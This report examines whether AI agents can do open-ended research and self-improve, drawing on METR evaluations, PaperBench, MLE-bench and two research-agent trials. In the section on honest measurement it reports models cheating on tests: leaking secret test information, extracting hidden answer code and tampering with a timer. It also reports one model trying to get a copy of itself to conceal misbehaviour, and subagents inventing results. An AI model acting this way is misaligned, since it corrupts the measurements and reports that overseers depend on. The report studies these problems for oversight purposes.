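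One question was how far people can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables has drifted from the data it is suited to. The researchers behind each paper wrote the question without hinting at a promising approach, and later scored the agent's paper from 1 to 6, as if reviewing it for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave the personas paper a 2 ("Reject") and the other a 1 ("Strong Reject").

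Both agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the researchers' own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, got weak results, and dropped them. They had started with their most ambitious ideas, so the ones they moved on to were less and less interesting.

The personas agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, and did not resume looking for a solution in the roughly 110 hours left before its original deadline. It wrote a paper arguing that no useful detector of this kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, a researcher who had worked on that question, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a handful of failed attempts.

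A separate copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper and a review form, reviewed the agents' drafts about fifteen times and never recommended acceptance. Its reviews included many of the objections that the human experts later raised, along with minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as equally serious. They needed to start again, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims.

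This may mean that a model can recognise poor research before it can do good research. If so, developers could use such reviews to train models to do better research. But both papers deserved rejection, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewer could distinguish good papers from bad or would have rejected any paper.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They had also spent months on their own answers, which could make them less receptive to a different one. Some members of the core team openly acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing, which may have pushed one towards its negative claim. Nobody gave outside researchers the same six days for comparison, and many would presumably have failed as well.

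These are good reasons not to generalise far, but they don't make the papers any better. Reviewers at large conferences often disagree about borderline submissions, but scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 from confident experts are below borderline. The run with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same failures, although that agent found and used a dataset with real drift, while the Claude agent had relied mainly on artificial examples.

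METR found a similar weakness in tests in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works well for coding and mathematics because a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

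Research judgement is the hardest kind of expert assistance to replace, and 2026 models have narrowed this gap the least. Some routes across the red line may not require it, since a system that rebuilt itself from a known recipe would not have to choose a new research question. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much on steadily raising a known score.

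Anthropic's recent progress suggests that a model can contribute a great deal without good judgement of its own. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined the company's internal data between August and October 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, again with great uncertainty. Staff told METR that research was advancing mainly with AI's help and not through fully autonomous contributions, so people were still supplying the judgement.

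### Honest measurement

A system that improves itself needs a reliable way to measure whether it has got better. If it can tamper with the test, it may raise its score without becoming more capable, which would not count as improvement under the red line. Reward hacking therefore makes it harder for an AI to improve itself alone, because somebody has to check that its gains are real.

Cheating was already common in 2025. In one RE-Bench task, o3 tampered with the timer, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) mentions that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. METR revised its tasks in January 2026, partly to remove or repair those that were easy to exploit.

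The problem got worse with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

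METR could no longer say how capable the model was, because its time horizon depended almost entirely on how the testers counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

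None of these methods is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

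METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement is plausible, but it is an informed estimate, not a test result. OpenAI had the right to review the text before publication. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

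The model cheated openly, which somewhat reassured METR because it meant that OpenAI's monitoring could catch bad behaviour. METR would worry more if a later model seemed much better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported that the model once tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Breaking a test's rules is also relevant to the approval condition, because the agent is doing something people have told it not to do.

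Agents don't always cheat. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code from their experiments and found no significant reward hacking. When the evidence went against an attractive claim, the agents dropped it and recorded a negative result. Subagents (helpers that the main agent started) invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent, which had been told to check, caught every case. The agents may have cheated less in these projects because there was no automatic scorer to exploit. METR thinks the wording of a task and the prompts in a scaffold can also affect how often a model cheats.

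### Missing ability and missing access

An agent with one GPU cannot train a frontier model, however skilled it is. Agents in PaperBench and MLE-bench had a single mid-range GPU and did not have a frontier company's data or training systems. An agent's failure on these tests shows a lack of ability only if it would also have failed with more resources.

In several cases, more resources would not have helped. GPT-4o ignored its second GPU on MLE-bench, and the agents that worked on the unpublished papers left most of their money unspent. The original researchers had used far more computing power and time, but they objected mainly to the agents' choice of experiments and data, not to the number of experiments.

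Outside tests can also make the best systems look weaker than they are. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited how well the version available to them, Claude Fable 5, could do frontier AI research. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that companies also have more powerful unreleased models and run them with vastly more computing power.

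Inside a company, a model can have access that outside tests don't give it. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the final stages of training a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this, so outsiders can't tell how much the researchers had to do themselves. A smaller model is also unlikely to count as a successor of similar ability.

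METR looked for other obstacles at Anthropic. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months, though METR has little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers can't check it.

Lack of access is a much weaker safeguard than lack of ability, because a developer can give a model a cluster of chips just by changing its permissions, while improving its judgement takes research. Even if access controls count under the red line, they keep a capable model from crossing it only as long as they remain in place and work.

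### Would better scaffolds have closed the gaps?

Low scores may reflect a poor scaffold rather than a weak model, and the benchmark results support this argument. Starace and colleagues expected better scaffolds to raise scores on PaperBench, and AiScientist later raised them. On MLE-bench, GPT-4o won about eleven times as many medals with one scaffold as with another. If scaffolds matter that much, the models of 2025 may have been closer to the red line than their scores suggest.

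PaperBench shows that the argument is only partly right. The scaffold that kept models from stopping early helped o1 but hurt Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It fixed a fault that Claude seldom had, and its new instructions apparently suited Claude badly.

A scaffold's effect therefore depends on the model, so someone has to find the right match. People who do this for each new model are supplying expert help before the agent starts. The gains were also limited to part of the job. With its better scaffold, o1 wrote more than twice as much code that the benchmark judged correct, but it still did not match a single result.

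Changing the software around a model affected METR's time horizons less than it affected either benchmark. In January 2026, METR compared five models on its old and new testing platforms, using the same tasks. o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Replacing o3 with Claude Opus 4.5 at least tripled the horizon on either platform. METR was not trying to find the best scaffold for each model, so a team that did try might have lengthened the horizons more.

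Scaffolds help most when a task has a score. On MLE-bench, AIDE searches through many solutions, which requires a quick way to tell good ones from bad, and open-ended research rarely has one.

Kirgis and colleagues tried to build better judgement into their scaffold after seeing agents commit to ideas too quickly. They barred the agent from starting its paper during the first 48 hours unless a subagent decided that it had explored enough. The rule didn't work. One weakness was that the exception left the decision to the same kind of model whose judgement was in doubt. More reasoning did help. In earlier trials with less reasoning, the agents skimmed the literature and produced papers too poor to send to the experts.

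Two-thirds of the collaborators surveyed thought the scaffold's limitations might explain a failed run. The rerun in Codex could not rule this out, because the researchers spent less time adapting Codex than they had spent on the first scaffold. They also gave Claude Fable 5 the full log of the trial runs and asked it to improve the OpenClaw scaffold. It made sweeping changes based on a single example and swapped one rule for another without addressing the main problems. The agents had made much the same mistakes in their research.
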